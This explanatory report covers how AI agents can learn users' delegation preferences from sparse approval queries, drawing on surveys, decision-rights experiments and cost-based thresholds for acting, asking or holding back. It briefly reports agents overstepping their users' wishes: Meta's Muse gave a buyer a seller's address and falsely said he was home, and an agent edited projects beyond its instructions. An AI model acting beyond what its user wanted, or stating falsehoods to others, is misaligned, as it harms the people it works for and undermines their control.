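# Learning a user's delegation preferences from sparse approval queries

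## What is a delegation preference, and why must it be learned from so few answers?

A delegation preference is a person's wish about whether a software agent should act alone, ask first or never act on a certain kind of decision. These preferences now matter in practice because agents read people's mail, rearrange their calendars and spend their money, and people differ in how much of this work they want to hand over. The delegation boundary is the line between the decisions a user hands over and those they reserve. One way for an agent to find it is to ask the user about particular actions and infer the boundary from the answers. But a user will answer only a few such questions, while there are thousands of possible actions.

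Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The system's language model produces only text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a short line that names a function and fills in the details, which ordinary software then carries out. In an example from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 test scenarios for agents, the model calls the function remove_file with the path Downloads/preview.png and the mode "trash". The software moves the picture to the trash and reports back, and the model writes its next call. Larger tasks take a chain of calls. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that books a flight by picking a travel tool, fetching the user's name and date of birth from its memory,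 supplying the card details and making the reservation. A chatbot waits after each response, but Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, two agents for the general public, run in a loop, as Sataua explains in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026), and so can take further steps while the user is looking elsewhere.

An approval query is a request for permission that software can show the user after a model writes a tool call and before the call runs. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, it appears as a card that describes the app and the proposed action, with buttons to decline or allow it.

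A user's delegation preferences can be thought of as a long table with a row for every kind of decision in every context, and one of three entries in each row: act alone, ask first, or never act. The table has to include context because people's answers depend on it. When Wu and colleagues asked people about a travel-planning assistant, 43.9 percent of the answers about calendar data let the assistant always share it, compared with 17.8 percent of the answers about the cloud drive, which held the passport scans. The entries also vary from person to person. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, imagine a product-wide rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule would not suit a traveller who books through a specialist agency, or one who wants the details sent to nobody.

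The three entries are a simplification because they record only who makes the final decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve (2026)*, a study of adults' preferences across 45 scenarios from nine areas of life, found that participants distinguished how much of the work the AI should do, how closely they wanted to work with it, how far it should lead, and where human authority should remain. Many wanted an AI that does a substantial part of a task and leaves the final decision to them. "Ask first" is therefore not a midpoint between doing a job oneself and delegating it. A user may be happy for the agent to compare forty hotels and draft the booking, but still want to approve it.

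### Four things that look like permission

What an agent can do depends on its tools and the accounts the user has connected. Commercial products already control this separately from approval. In managed workspaces, OpenAI has one set of controls for which actions are available and another for when ChatGPT asks before taking them.

Task authorization is different. An action is authorized if it falls within what the user asked for. Two scenarios in DelegationBench have the same proposed calendar edit but different user instructions: "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" and "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find." The edit carries out the first instruction but goes beyond the second.

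Authorization doesn't settle whether an agent should ask first. A user who tells an agent to buy a train ticket has authorized a purchase but may still want to see the price before the agent pays. A person can also regard an action as outside the request and still not mind it. Pochampally tested ten language models on twelve pairs of cases that differed in whether the instruction covered the action. When it didn't, every model's willingness to act fell, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Three human annotators moved much less. Their votes for acting fell from 80.6 to 52.8 percent, and in eight of the twelve unrequested cases most of them would still have let the agent go ahead. Three computer-science students are a small and narrow sample, but their votes are enough to show that people can accept actions they didn't request.

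Lastly, the agent may lack a fact. An agent that finds two files called final_report.pdf has to ask which one the user means, and a plain "yes" would not answer the question. DelegationBench therefore scores requests for permission and requests for information as separate responses. Mixing the two would corrupt the data an agent learns from. In a sample of half a million completed turns of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Anthropic attributed 11 percent of the agent's stops to seeking approval, 13 percent to clarifying a vague request and 12 percent to missing passwords or access. Only the stops for approval are directly about what the user wants to delegate.

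A refusal is hard to interpret for the same reason. The user may be refusing because the action wasn't part of the job, because the agent picked the wrong file, or because they never want any agent to do such a thing. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they answer such queries. They recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended, and the rejection of one action from the rejection of a whole approach.

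### The usual answers

Wu and colleagues gave about 200 participants four possible answers to each request for data: "Yes, always share", "Yes, but ask me next time", "No, but ask me next time" and "No, never share". Most permission menus offer variations on these.

Only "always" and "never" are standing rules, which settle future actions as well as the present one. With either of the two middle answers, the user decides the present action and asks to be queried again next time. The agent gets no hint of how the user will answer then, or whether after ten more queries they would rather it stopped asking. A bare "allow once" reveals even less, because it shows that the user was content for the action to happen but not whether they were glad of the question or annoyed by it.

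On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8 percent of requests and "never" for 10.7 percent, so more than half of their answers set no rule for future requests, even though the study had told them they were training an assistant. People doing real work have less reason to think about future requests.

Products do not always offer the full set of options. The card that OpenAI describes can include buttons for declining, allowing once, allowing low-risk actions from then on and, for some personal accounts, "Always allow", but it has no "never" button. A user can give ChatGPT a standing yes from the card but has to give a standing no elsewhere, or the agent has to guess it from repeated refusals. "Allow low-risk actions" is an unusual standing rule because the product determines which actions count as low-risk.

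Some designers fill the gap by treating every answer as a rule. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 permission systems and found two that update their policy whenever the user allows or denies something, so an approval meant for one occasion becomes a general one. The user cannot prevent or reverse these updates.

### Two errors, and coverage

An agent with an imperfect idea of its user's wishes can make two kinds of mistake. It can act without asking when the user would have refused or wanted to decide, which is a false allow. It can also make a needless query, asking about an action the user would gladly have left to it.

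Matt Robb, a Toronto man, experienced a false allow in September 2026 when he had Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had given the agent his building's address as a pickup point and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, but he expected another query before any visit. Muse accepted an offer, sent the address and told the buyer that Robb was at home when he was not. A Meta executive said the company's review had found no breach of privacy controls. That may well be right, but it was still a false allow, because the standard is what the user wanted, not what the settings permitted. This holds even if Robb would have agreed to the sale, because he wanted to make that decision himself.

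Coverage is the share of decisions that a system settles without asking the user. It includes the actions an agent takes alone and any it declines alone under a "never". A made-up example shows how coverage relates to the two errors. Suppose an agent considers 100 actions in a week. The user would happily leave 80 of them to the agent and would refuse, or want to decide, the other 20. For each action, the agent estimates how likely the user is to be content with its acting alone. It acts if the estimate reaches a threshold and otherwise asks.

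| When the agent acts alone | Actions taken alone | False allows | Needless queries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0% |
| When at least 95% sure | 40 | 1 | 41 | 40% |
| When at least 80% sure | 75 | 5 | 10 | 75% |
| Always | 100 | 20 | 0 | 100% |

Each step down the table reduces needless queries but adds false allows. An agent can bring either error to zero while knowing nothing about its user, so a low rate of false allows can't be judged without the rate of needless queries, or at least the coverage, that went with it. For example, when tested on real answers, Wu and colleagues' predictor of data-sharing decisions was right 85.1 percent of the time overall and 94.4 percent of the time in the cases where it was confident. The other cases would have to go back to the user.

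Better knowledge can reduce both errors at once, which moving the threshold can't do. If the cautious agent in the second row learned that this user never minds having newsletters archived, it could avoid some of its 41 needless queries without adding a single false allow. The models in DelegationBench seem to differ in both threshold and knowledge. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite acted in 20.2 percent of the cases where most annotators would have held back, and held back in 29.0 percent of those where they would have acted. For Gemini 3.6 Flash the figures were 25.3 and 23.5 percent, which looks like much the same judgement with a threshold that lets it act more often. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, at 58.8 and 25.8 percent, did worse than Gemini 3.6 Flash on both counts, which a different threshold alone can't explain. These figures compare the models with a small panel's idea of sensible conduct.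 No model had any answers from the person it was supposed to be working for, and a learner of delegation preferences aims to make better decisions by using such answers.

### Why the answers stay few

The table of preferences has far more rows than anyone could fill in. Wu and colleagues used 21 tools and 142 types of data in their study, which would make nearly 3,000 pairs if every tool could request every type, even without counting the different purposes the data might serve. Each participant answered 20 permission questions. Asking everything at installation, as older phone apps did, would not help much, because what an agent needs becomes clear only as the task unfolds. Asking at the moment of use suits phones, where an app needs only a few things, such as the location or the camera, but an agent may need several for one errand and would have to ask about each.

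Users also become less attentive as approval queries accumulate, an effect called approval fatigue. It probably helps explain why Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, a figure from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some users turn the queries off altogether, and the agent then receives no answers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, found that 80 involved automatic approval, and describes users who chose it rather than answer hundreds of prompts per session.

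An agent that asks about actions as they arise will gather most of its answers on routine matters, where a mistake does little harm. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent to be irreversible. If an agent's actions followed that rate and were independent of one another, the chance of meeting no irreversible action in the first hundred would be 0.992 to the power of 100, or about 45 percent. A personal assistant would probably meet them sooner, since nearly half of the sampled calls came from software engineering and sending an email to a customer counts as irreversible. But there are many kinds of irreversible action, and an answer about sending an email is poor evidence about deleting a folder.

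### Mara's assistant

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case. Mara's assistant is an agent with access to her email, her calendar and a means of payment. It has sent her seven approval queries so far. Each of her answers applied only to the action in question, so she has set no standing rule.

| Area | Mara's answers so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Archive a newsletter: approved five times | Deleting a newsletter; archiving a receipt or a friend's letter; sending a reply in her name |
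| Calendar | Move an internal meeting: approved once | Moving a client meeting; cancelling a meeting; moving an internal one at an hour's notice |
| Purchases | Spend 60 dollars: refused once | Spending 10 dollars; repeating an earlier order; spending 60 dollars on something else |

Five of the seven answers concern the same harmless act. They make it likely that Mara will approve a sixth newsletter, but they don't show whether she would like the agent to stop asking. They also give little evidence about deletion, which looks similar on the screen but may be impossible to undo. Mara may have approved moving the internal meeting because it was internal, because the new time was convenient, or because she didn't care much about that meeting.

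The refused purchase has the most possible explanations. Mara may have thought 60 dollars was too much, disliked the item or the shop, or not wanted to buy anything that day. She may want to approve every purchase herself, in which case the right entry is "ask first", or she may want to keep the agent away from her money, which would make it "never". For now, some products would make this choice unnecessary. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase an agent makes, and the user has to approve each one, for instance with a fingerprint. According to Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, the company expects that users will eventually be able to approve purchases in advance by spending limit, category or period. An assistant that had to propose such a limit for Mara would have only one refusal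 to go on, and that refusal is compatible with a limit of 50 dollars, a limit of zero, and no fixed limit at all.

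## Which decisions do people want to keep for themselves?

Mara may have refused the 60-dollar purchase because of the price, or because she likes to do her own shopping. The agent has so few answers from her that it has to start with some idea of what usually matters to people. Researchers have studied this by asking people which tasks they would hand over and by measuring what they will give up to stay in charge. They have found that risk only partly explains which decisions people keep for themselves.

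### How much of the work, and who decides

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. All of them had used AI before, and 88 percent considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. Each person rated one scenario from each of nine areas of life, picked at random from the five in that area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from "none" (scored 0) to "the entire amount" (scored 4).

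People chose "none" in 16 percent of answers and "the entire amount" in 15 percent, and about half the answers were "a moderate amount" or "a lot". Travel had the highest average, 2.40, followed closely by communication, which included drafting messages and scheduling appointments, at 2.37. Mental health had the lowest, 1.51. Personal finance was in the middle at 2.07, but people gave the AI nothing to do in 18.7 percent of answers and everything in 17.0 percent, so an assistant that applied that average to everyone's finances would suit neither group.

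Knowing which area of life a decision belongs to doesn't help much in predicting whether someone will want to keep it. A rough calculation from the published percentages and averages suggests that the area accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in answers. The rest comes from differences between people, differences between tasks within an area, and survey noise. Wu and colleagues also found that permission choices differ by domain, but knowing the domain gives an agent little more than a starting guess.

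Participants answered separate questions about how much collaboration a task would need and how much the AI should lead if it worked with a person. Those who wanted the AI to lead also tended to want it to do more of the work. Once the researchers controlled for the other answers, the amount of collaboration participants thought a task needed was not associated with how much of the work they wanted the AI to do. So a person can want an agent to do most of a task and still expect to be closely involved.

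The researchers call these dimensions execution, collaboration and leadership. No survey question measured the fourth, authority over the final decision, which came from 2,156 written descriptions of how people would like the AI to do a task. One participant wanted the AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Only 8.8 percent of the descriptions explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override, which is low for a study that reports a recurring preference for "bounded autonomy". But the question didn't mention approval, so people who took it for granted had no particular reason to write it down.

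An approval query only establishes whether the system has permission to act. When Mara agreed to move the internal meeting, her answer didn't show whether she wanted to pick the new time herself.

### Wanting more involvement than experts think necessary

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from a government database of job tasks. Before rating a task, the workers considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they feared for their jobs. Even so, the average answer favoured automation for 46.1 percent of the tasks. In 69 percent of the responses that were at least moderately in favour, the worker wanted to free up time for more valuable work. Average scores were rarely extreme, with about 7 percent of tasks at 4 or more out of 5 and about 6 percent at 2 or less.

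The workers also placed each task on a Human Agency Scale. At H1 the AI handles the task on its own, at H3 the AI and the person are equal partners, and at H5 the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. Fifty-two AI experts used the same scale to judge what was technically feasible. The workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5 percent of the tasks, the same level for 26.9 percent, and a lower level for about a quarter. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations.

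This gap may reflect doubts about AI rather than a wish for more control than the work requires. The question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", so a worker who doubted the AI would give a high answer even without wanting to stay involved. Among the workers who voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI, 45 percent distrusted its accuracy, capability or reliability. AI has become much more capable since these workers answered in early 2025, so the gap may have narrowed.

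The automation question is easier to interpret because workers were asked to suppose that an AI could do the whole task. Their answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with the experts' ratings of what AI could actually do. An agent therefore can't assume that a user wants to hand over a task just because the agent is good at it.

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, tried to explain such preferences before today's agents existed. They proposed four factors: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the AI. They collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks. Each respondent rated a single task and chose one of four arrangements, from doing it without AI to full automation. The most common choice was for the person to lead and the AI to help, and no task had an average that favoured full automation.

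People also disagreed with one another about the same task. For tasks that respondents would do themselves, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha was 0.063, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because each task had only five respondents. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner were among the most contentious tasks. A standard table of preferences could not fit people who differ this much.

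Trust had the strongest relationship with delegation in Lubars and Tan's data and again in the 2026 survey, where each extra point of trust in the AI was associated with wanting about half a point more automation. This finding is of limited use to an agent because "I trust an AI to do this" and "I want an AI to do this" are nearly the same answer, and the participants gave both in one sitting. An agent also can't infer a person's trust from a calendar entry. The 2026 participants also wanted more automation for tasks on which they had already used AI. Experience may make people more willing to delegate, or people who like delegating may start using AI sooner.

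### Deciding for its own sake

A person may want to make a decision even when someone else would make it just as well. This preference is hard to observe in daily life, because people who refuse to delegate may do so because they expect a worse result. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment that separates the value of control from the value of the outcome.

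In a game played for real money, a participant could keep control of a project or hand it to a partner. Whoever had control chose how much effort to put in. More effort cost more money but made the project more likely to succeed. The participant decided what to do if they kept control, and named the lowest effort from the partner at which they would hand it over. At that minimum, the participant should find the two options equally attractive. Each option is a gamble with a known chance of success and known payoffs. The experimenters later presented the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision right attached, and measured the sure sum each was worth to the participant.

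Let *c* be the sure sum for the gamble that came with control and *d* the sure sum for the gamble that came with handing it over. The participant had treated the two options as equally good, so *c* and *d* would be equal if the participant cared only about outcomes. If *d* is larger, the participant required a better gamble before giving up control, and *d* − *c* is the value they placed on the right to decide in itself. A dislike of risk can't explain the difference, since the same person priced both lotteries. Most participants placed a positive value on control, and on average *d* was about 17 percent higher than *c*. At that rate, someone who valued their own choice at $100 would let another person choose only if they valued the result at about $117 or more.

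The partner in this game was a person with their own interests, so the 17 percent doesn't carry over directly to software, but the motive for keeping control probably does. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) describes experiments in France and Japan that tested three possible reasons for valuing control: independence from other people, power, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect, and it did in both countries. Power and independence from other people matter little when the delegate is a program, but someone who wants to manage by themselves loses some self-reliance whether they delegate to a colleague or a software agent.

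In *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025), participants could delegate decisions to an AI and, separately, to a human. They delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, although they were more willing to delegate to the AI. The researchers suggest that reluctance to rely on algorithms may come less from distrust than from a general wish to decide for oneself. This seems to conflict with the surveys, in which trust mattered most. That may be because survey participants had to imagine how good the AI was, while these participants knew.

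Let *G* be how much better off the user would be, in time, money and avoided mistakes, if the agent decided, and let *v* be what making the decision is worth to the user in itself. The user will want to delegate only if *G* is greater than *v*. An agent that infers preferences from risk alone in effect sets *v* to zero, so it will tend to make false allows on harmless decisions that the user would have liked to make. Nothing goes wrong afterwards that would alert the agent to its mistake.

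For example, on Lubars and Tan's scale from 1 (no AI) to 4 (full automation), scheduling an important business meeting averaged 3.0 and reading bedtime stories to one's child averaged 1.8, even though respondents saw the meeting as riskier. The stories differed in that people wanted to read them. They rated their motivation to do it for its own sake at 4.8 out of 5, compared with 2.6 for the meeting. An agent that went by risk would have offered to read the stories and left the meeting to the parent. These averages come from about five people each, so they only illustrate the point.

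### What moves a permission decision

Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they respond when an agent wants to take a particular step, which surveys about whole tasks don't show. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant access if it was read-only. More than 80 percent were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and a similar share when its access had clear limits.

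Sensitive data was entirely ruled out by 61.7 percent of respondents, email and other personal information by 58.9 percent, and administrator rights by 56.1 percent. Mara's assistant couldn't do its job without access to email and other personal information. But these respondents were thinking mainly of agents that write code, which seldom need anybody's email. Such a refusal probably applies only to one agent doing one job, so it would be a mistake to apply it to another.

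Three in ten respondents were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 22.4 percent preferred to be asked every time rather than give blanket permission. For this second group, "ask first" is a lasting preference, and an agent that treats each approval as a step towards acting alone will infer the wrong preference.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers of adaptive permission systems against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. A third of the respondents admitted that they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions but, after many similar requests, "stopped caring". Another often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver something. Yet 31.8 percent of respondents reported watching an agent less closely because it had proved reliable, which is a good reason to relax. The clicks look the same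 in all of these cases, so Mara's five newsletter approvals could have come from indifference, haste or real contentment. The study relied on self-reports, so it may well understate how often people approve without reading.

### What the learner has to represent

An agent needs to describe actions by the features that matter to users so that it can apply a user's answer about one action to another. The evidence supports five such features, some more strongly than others.

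Stakes clearly matter to people who answer approval queries. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6 percent checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 70.1 percent supervised an agent more closely when the work was important or risky. The surveys of whole tasks found much less evidence that stakes matter. Lubars and Tan found no significant link between any of their risk measures and the wish to delegate, after correcting for the number of tests they ran. In the 2026 survey, a task's effect on a person's long-term well-being or identity didn't predict automation either. One explanation is that stakes affect who should have the final say more than how much of the work an AI should do. If so, high stakes are a reason to move an action from "act alone" to "ask first", but a poor reason to assume "never".

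There is less evidence about reversibility, because none of the three surveys of whole tasks measured it. Among the software practitioners, 69.2 percent were less likely to allow an agent to delete files, and 23.4 percent would never allow it. One interviewee who was wary of deletion relied on backups and Git, which keeps earlier versions of files, so that mistakes could be undone. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a deletion that is easy to undo can be much less risky than one that is not. "Delete" is therefore too coarse a category for Mara's assistant, because moving a newsletter to a trash folder for 30 days is closer to archiving it than to erasing it.

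The evidence is mixed on whether people prefer to keep tasks that affect others. In the 2026 survey, people's ratings of how much a task influenced the well-being of those they cared about were not independently associated with automation. But in Lubars and Tan's survey, the need for social skills had the strongest negative correlation with delegation, at about −0.3, and Shao and colleagues' workers associated their H5 tasks with interpersonal communication. People may be protecting the relationship itself more than preventing harm to the other person. That would fit the high score for communication in the 2026 survey, which included translation and making appointments, where the other party is often a stranger or an office. An agent should record who will receive a message and how that person is related to the user, because a user's choice to delegate a reply to a dentist's receptionist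 is weak evidence of whether they would delegate a reply to their sister.

There is good evidence that people consider whether an action fits the task when deciding whether to allow it. Two-thirds of the practitioners were less likely to allow an action that didn't match what they had asked for, and 63.6 percent checked unexpected requests more carefully. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it went beyond its instructions and changed others that its permissions covered. An agent can judge much of whether an action fits the task from the instruction itself, without knowing the user. But how much extra initiative a person will welcome is a matter of preference. Annotators in DelegationBench, for example, accepted many edits that nobody had requested.

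Enjoyment has a modest effect in both recent surveys. Shao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between enjoying a task and wanting it automated, and in the arts, design and media, workers on average favoured automating only 17.1 percent of tasks. One worker there welcomed help with repetitive and tedious parts of the workflow but added, "No content creation". In the 2026 survey, people who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less of it. Going from no worry to extreme worry lowered the automation score by about 0.3 points on a scale of 0 to 4, while an equally large change in trust raised it by 1.9. Lubars and Tan's correlation for intrinsic motivation, −0.10, was too small to remain significant after their correction. An effect that is small on average may still decide particular cases, such as choosing a friend's birthday present. A tool call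 for buying the present contains a shop, an item and a price, but not whether Mara was looking forward to choosing it.

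## When should an agent act, ask or hold back?

An agent that can't tell whether Mara wants to choose her friend's present herself can buy one, ask her, or do nothing, and any of these could be a mistake. In the 1990s, researchers studying mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the program can take the next step, developed a rule for choosing among these options. It weighs the chance that the user wants the action against the downsides of acting wrongly, of missing something useful, and of asking.

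Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set out the rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). Designers at the time disagreed about whether to focus on agents that would act for people or on better tools that people would operate themselves. Horvitz argued for combining the two and built an example called LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook.

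### LookOut's two thresholds

When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into two classes. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut kept learning during use by storing a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon after reading it.

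When the probability was low, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still start it by clicking an icon. When the probability was middling, it asked whether the user wanted help. When the probability was high, it worked out the date from phrases such as "sometime tomorrow" and, without asking, filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud and accepted "yeah" or "go away" as an answer.

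To find where these ranges should begin and end, Horvitz considered four outcomes: the user either wants the service or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a utility, which measures how good it is for the user. The expected utility of each option, acting or not acting, is the average of the utilities of its two possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On a graph of expected utility against the probability that the user wants the service, each option is a straight line. Acting is worse than not acting when the user certainly doesn't want the service and better when they certainly do, so the lines cross at a single threshold.

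Asking adds a third line to the graph. A question bothers an uninterested user less than an unwanted action would, but is less convenient for an interested user than getting the service directly. The line for asking can therefore be highest in the middle, which gives two thresholds, a lower one for opening a dialogue and a higher one for acting.

Both thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone deep in other work, which raises the threshold for acting. A user in a hurry loses more when help fails to appear, which lowers it. Horvitz collected data from several users on when to offer help, but gives no figures for how often LookOut's choices suited them, so the paper supports the rule by reasoning alone.

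### The rule in terms of costs

For approval queries, costs are easier to work with than utilities. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, *F* the cost of a wrong action, *M* the cost of missing a wanted one, and *c* the cost of asking. Acting rightly and holding back rightly cost nothing. Suppose too that the user always answers correctly and the agent does as it is told. The expected costs are then:

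- act: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- ask: *c*
- hold back: *p* × *M*

Asking is better than acting when *c* < (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*F*. Asking is better than holding back when *c* < *p* × *M*, that is, when *p* is above *c*/*M*. The agent should therefore hold back when *p* is below *c*/*M*, ask when *p* is between *c*/*M* and 1 − *c*/*F*, and act when *p* is above 1 − *c*/*F*.

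Suppose missing a useful action is five times as bad for Mara as answering one query, so we set *c* = 1 for the query and *M* = 5 for the missed action.

| Kind of action | *F* | Hold back | Ask | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo, such as erasing a folder | 100 | *p* below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.99 | *p* above 0.99 |
| Easy to undo, such as moving a newsletter to the trash | 4 | *p* below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.75 | *p* above 0.75 |

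An agent that is 90 percent sure of Mara's wishes should move the newsletter without asking but should ask before erasing the folder. If it couldn't ask, it would act whenever *p* exceeded *F*/(*F* + *M*), which is about 0.95 for the folder and 0.44 for the newsletter. Being able to ask raises the threshold for acting in both cases.

No value of *p* makes asking the best choice once *c* reaches *F* × *M*/(*F* + *M*), which is about 2.2 for the newsletter and 4.8 for the folder. If Mara is in a meeting and *c* is 3 units for an interruption, the agent shouldn't ask about the newsletter, but it should still ask about the folder if *p* is between 0.6 and 0.97.

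The same rule can be stated in terms of the value of information. Without an answer, the agent's best choice has an expected loss equal to the smaller of (1 − *p*) × *F* and *p* × *M*. A correct answer removes that loss, so it is worth that amount for the current decision, and the agent should ask if the amount is greater than *c*. At *p* = 0.9, an answer is worth 0.4 units for the newsletter and 4.5 for the folder.

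This calculation ignores how an answer would help with later decisions, which can matter a lot at the lower threshold. Suppose Mara's one refusal of a 60-dollar purchase lowers the agent's estimate for purchases to 0.15. The agent then stops proposing purchases, so it gets no more answers about them and can't learn that she only disliked the shop. If fifty more purchases are likely to come up, asking may be worthwhile even when the current purchase alone wouldn't justify it.

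### Thresholds that users set themselves

Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Laboratory had already built agents with two thresholds, though without deriving them from costs. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes one agent for email and another for scheduling meetings. Each watched its user work and stored every situation together with what the user did. In a new situation, the agent found the most similar stored situations, perhaps five, and used them to predict the user's action. If its confidence passed a "tell-me" threshold, it suggested the action. If its confidence passed a higher "do-it" threshold, it took the action without asking. Users set both thresholds separately for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. Maes kept this design in a 1994 article, which Fleming and Cohen (1998) summarize and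 criticize in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*.

The agents' confidence was a score built from distances between situations:

confidence = [1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) ÷ (*d*₂/*n*₂)] × *n*/*N*

Here *N* is the number of stored situations the agent consults, and *n* is the number of those that are reasonably similar to the new one. Of these *n* situations, *n*₁ led to the predicted action and *n*₂ led to a different one. The distances from the new situation to the closest member of each group are *d*₁ and *d*₂. Suppose the agent consults five newsletters, all similar to a new one. Mara archived four, the closest at a distance of 0.2, and kept one, at a distance of 0.6. The confidence that she will archive the new one is 1 − 0.05/0.6, or about 0.92, even though she kept one in five.

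A user therefore can't read a threshold of 0.9 as "right nine times in ten". Maes and Kozierok suggested showing users a graph of the agent's past predictions, right and wrong, to help them choose sensible thresholds. They tested seven scheduling agents on simulated users with several months' worth of meetings. The agents' confidence became high for most correct predictions and low for almost all wrong ones. They expected learning to take longer with real people, who are less consistent.

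An agent's confidence can also be low when the user clearly wants help. In an example from Fleming and Cohen, an email agent has learned to file messages from David Fleming in one folder and messages about the hockey pool in another. When David Fleming writes about the hockey pool, the two folders score 2.272 and 2.201. Confidence is therefore very low and the agent would probably do nothing, although the user surely wants the message filed somewhere. Their remedy was a third threshold, called "bother", for asking the user when two actions score about the same. The cost rule can be fixed in a similar way by basing the cost of holding back on the probability that the user wants any of the candidate actions, not just the most likely one.

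Horvitz pointed out that a user who picks a threshold is also judging how bad mistakes are. By the cost rule, a do-it threshold of *t* makes sense if *F* = *c*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.8 treats a wrong action as being as bad as 5 queries, and one of 0.99 treats it as being as bad as 100. If Mara set a single threshold of 0.9 for email, she would be treating a wrongly archived newsletter and a wrong reply to her sister as equally bad, each equivalent to 10 queries. Separate thresholds for archiving and replying would help, but they still wouldn't distinguish a reply to her sister from one to a dentist's receptionist. However, a user can see and change a threshold without estimating *F* or *c*. LookOut let users enter either the utilities or the thresholds.

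Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested fixed thresholds against a method that calculates the worth of each question. Their agents could ask any number of questions before committing to an answer, and each question cost points. Some agents asked until their stated confidence reached a set level, and some asked a set number of questions. The value-of-information agent simulated the possible replies to each question, estimated how much they would improve its final choice, and asked only if the gain exceeded the cost. In one task the agents had to identify animals, worth 1 point each, and diseases, worth 10. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash:

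| Cost of a question | Best fixed strategy | Its score | Value-of-information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The best fixed strategy changed as the penalty for asking a question rose, so a threshold tuned for one penalty would have been wrong for another. The value-of-information agent beat the best fixed strategy at the three lowest penalties, even though the researchers chose the fixed strategies with hindsight. It did worse at the two highest, probably because it overestimated how much its questions would help. Across all the tasks and both models tested, it matched or beat the best fixed strategy in 18 of 20 conditions. The questions were about facts and tastes, never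 permission, so the experiment is evidence about thresholds in general more than about delegation.

A fixed threshold can work well when the stakes stay the same. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that either accepts a language model's decision or sends the case to a human reviewer. The best threshold was consistently close to 0.5. Unlike that system, which repeats one kind of decision, Mara's assistant may go from handling a newsletter to handling a payment within a minute.

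### Guessing at costs and probabilities

In the moderation system, the cost of a review was the reviewer's time multiplied by their hourly pay, and the cost of an error was the business the company expected to lose when customers left. Neither calculation works for Mara, because nobody pays her to answer queries and a reply that annoys her sister has no price. The moderation figures also measure the company's losses. If the maker of a personal assistant set *F* by counting cancelled subscriptions, it would ignore mistakes that hurt users without driving them away.

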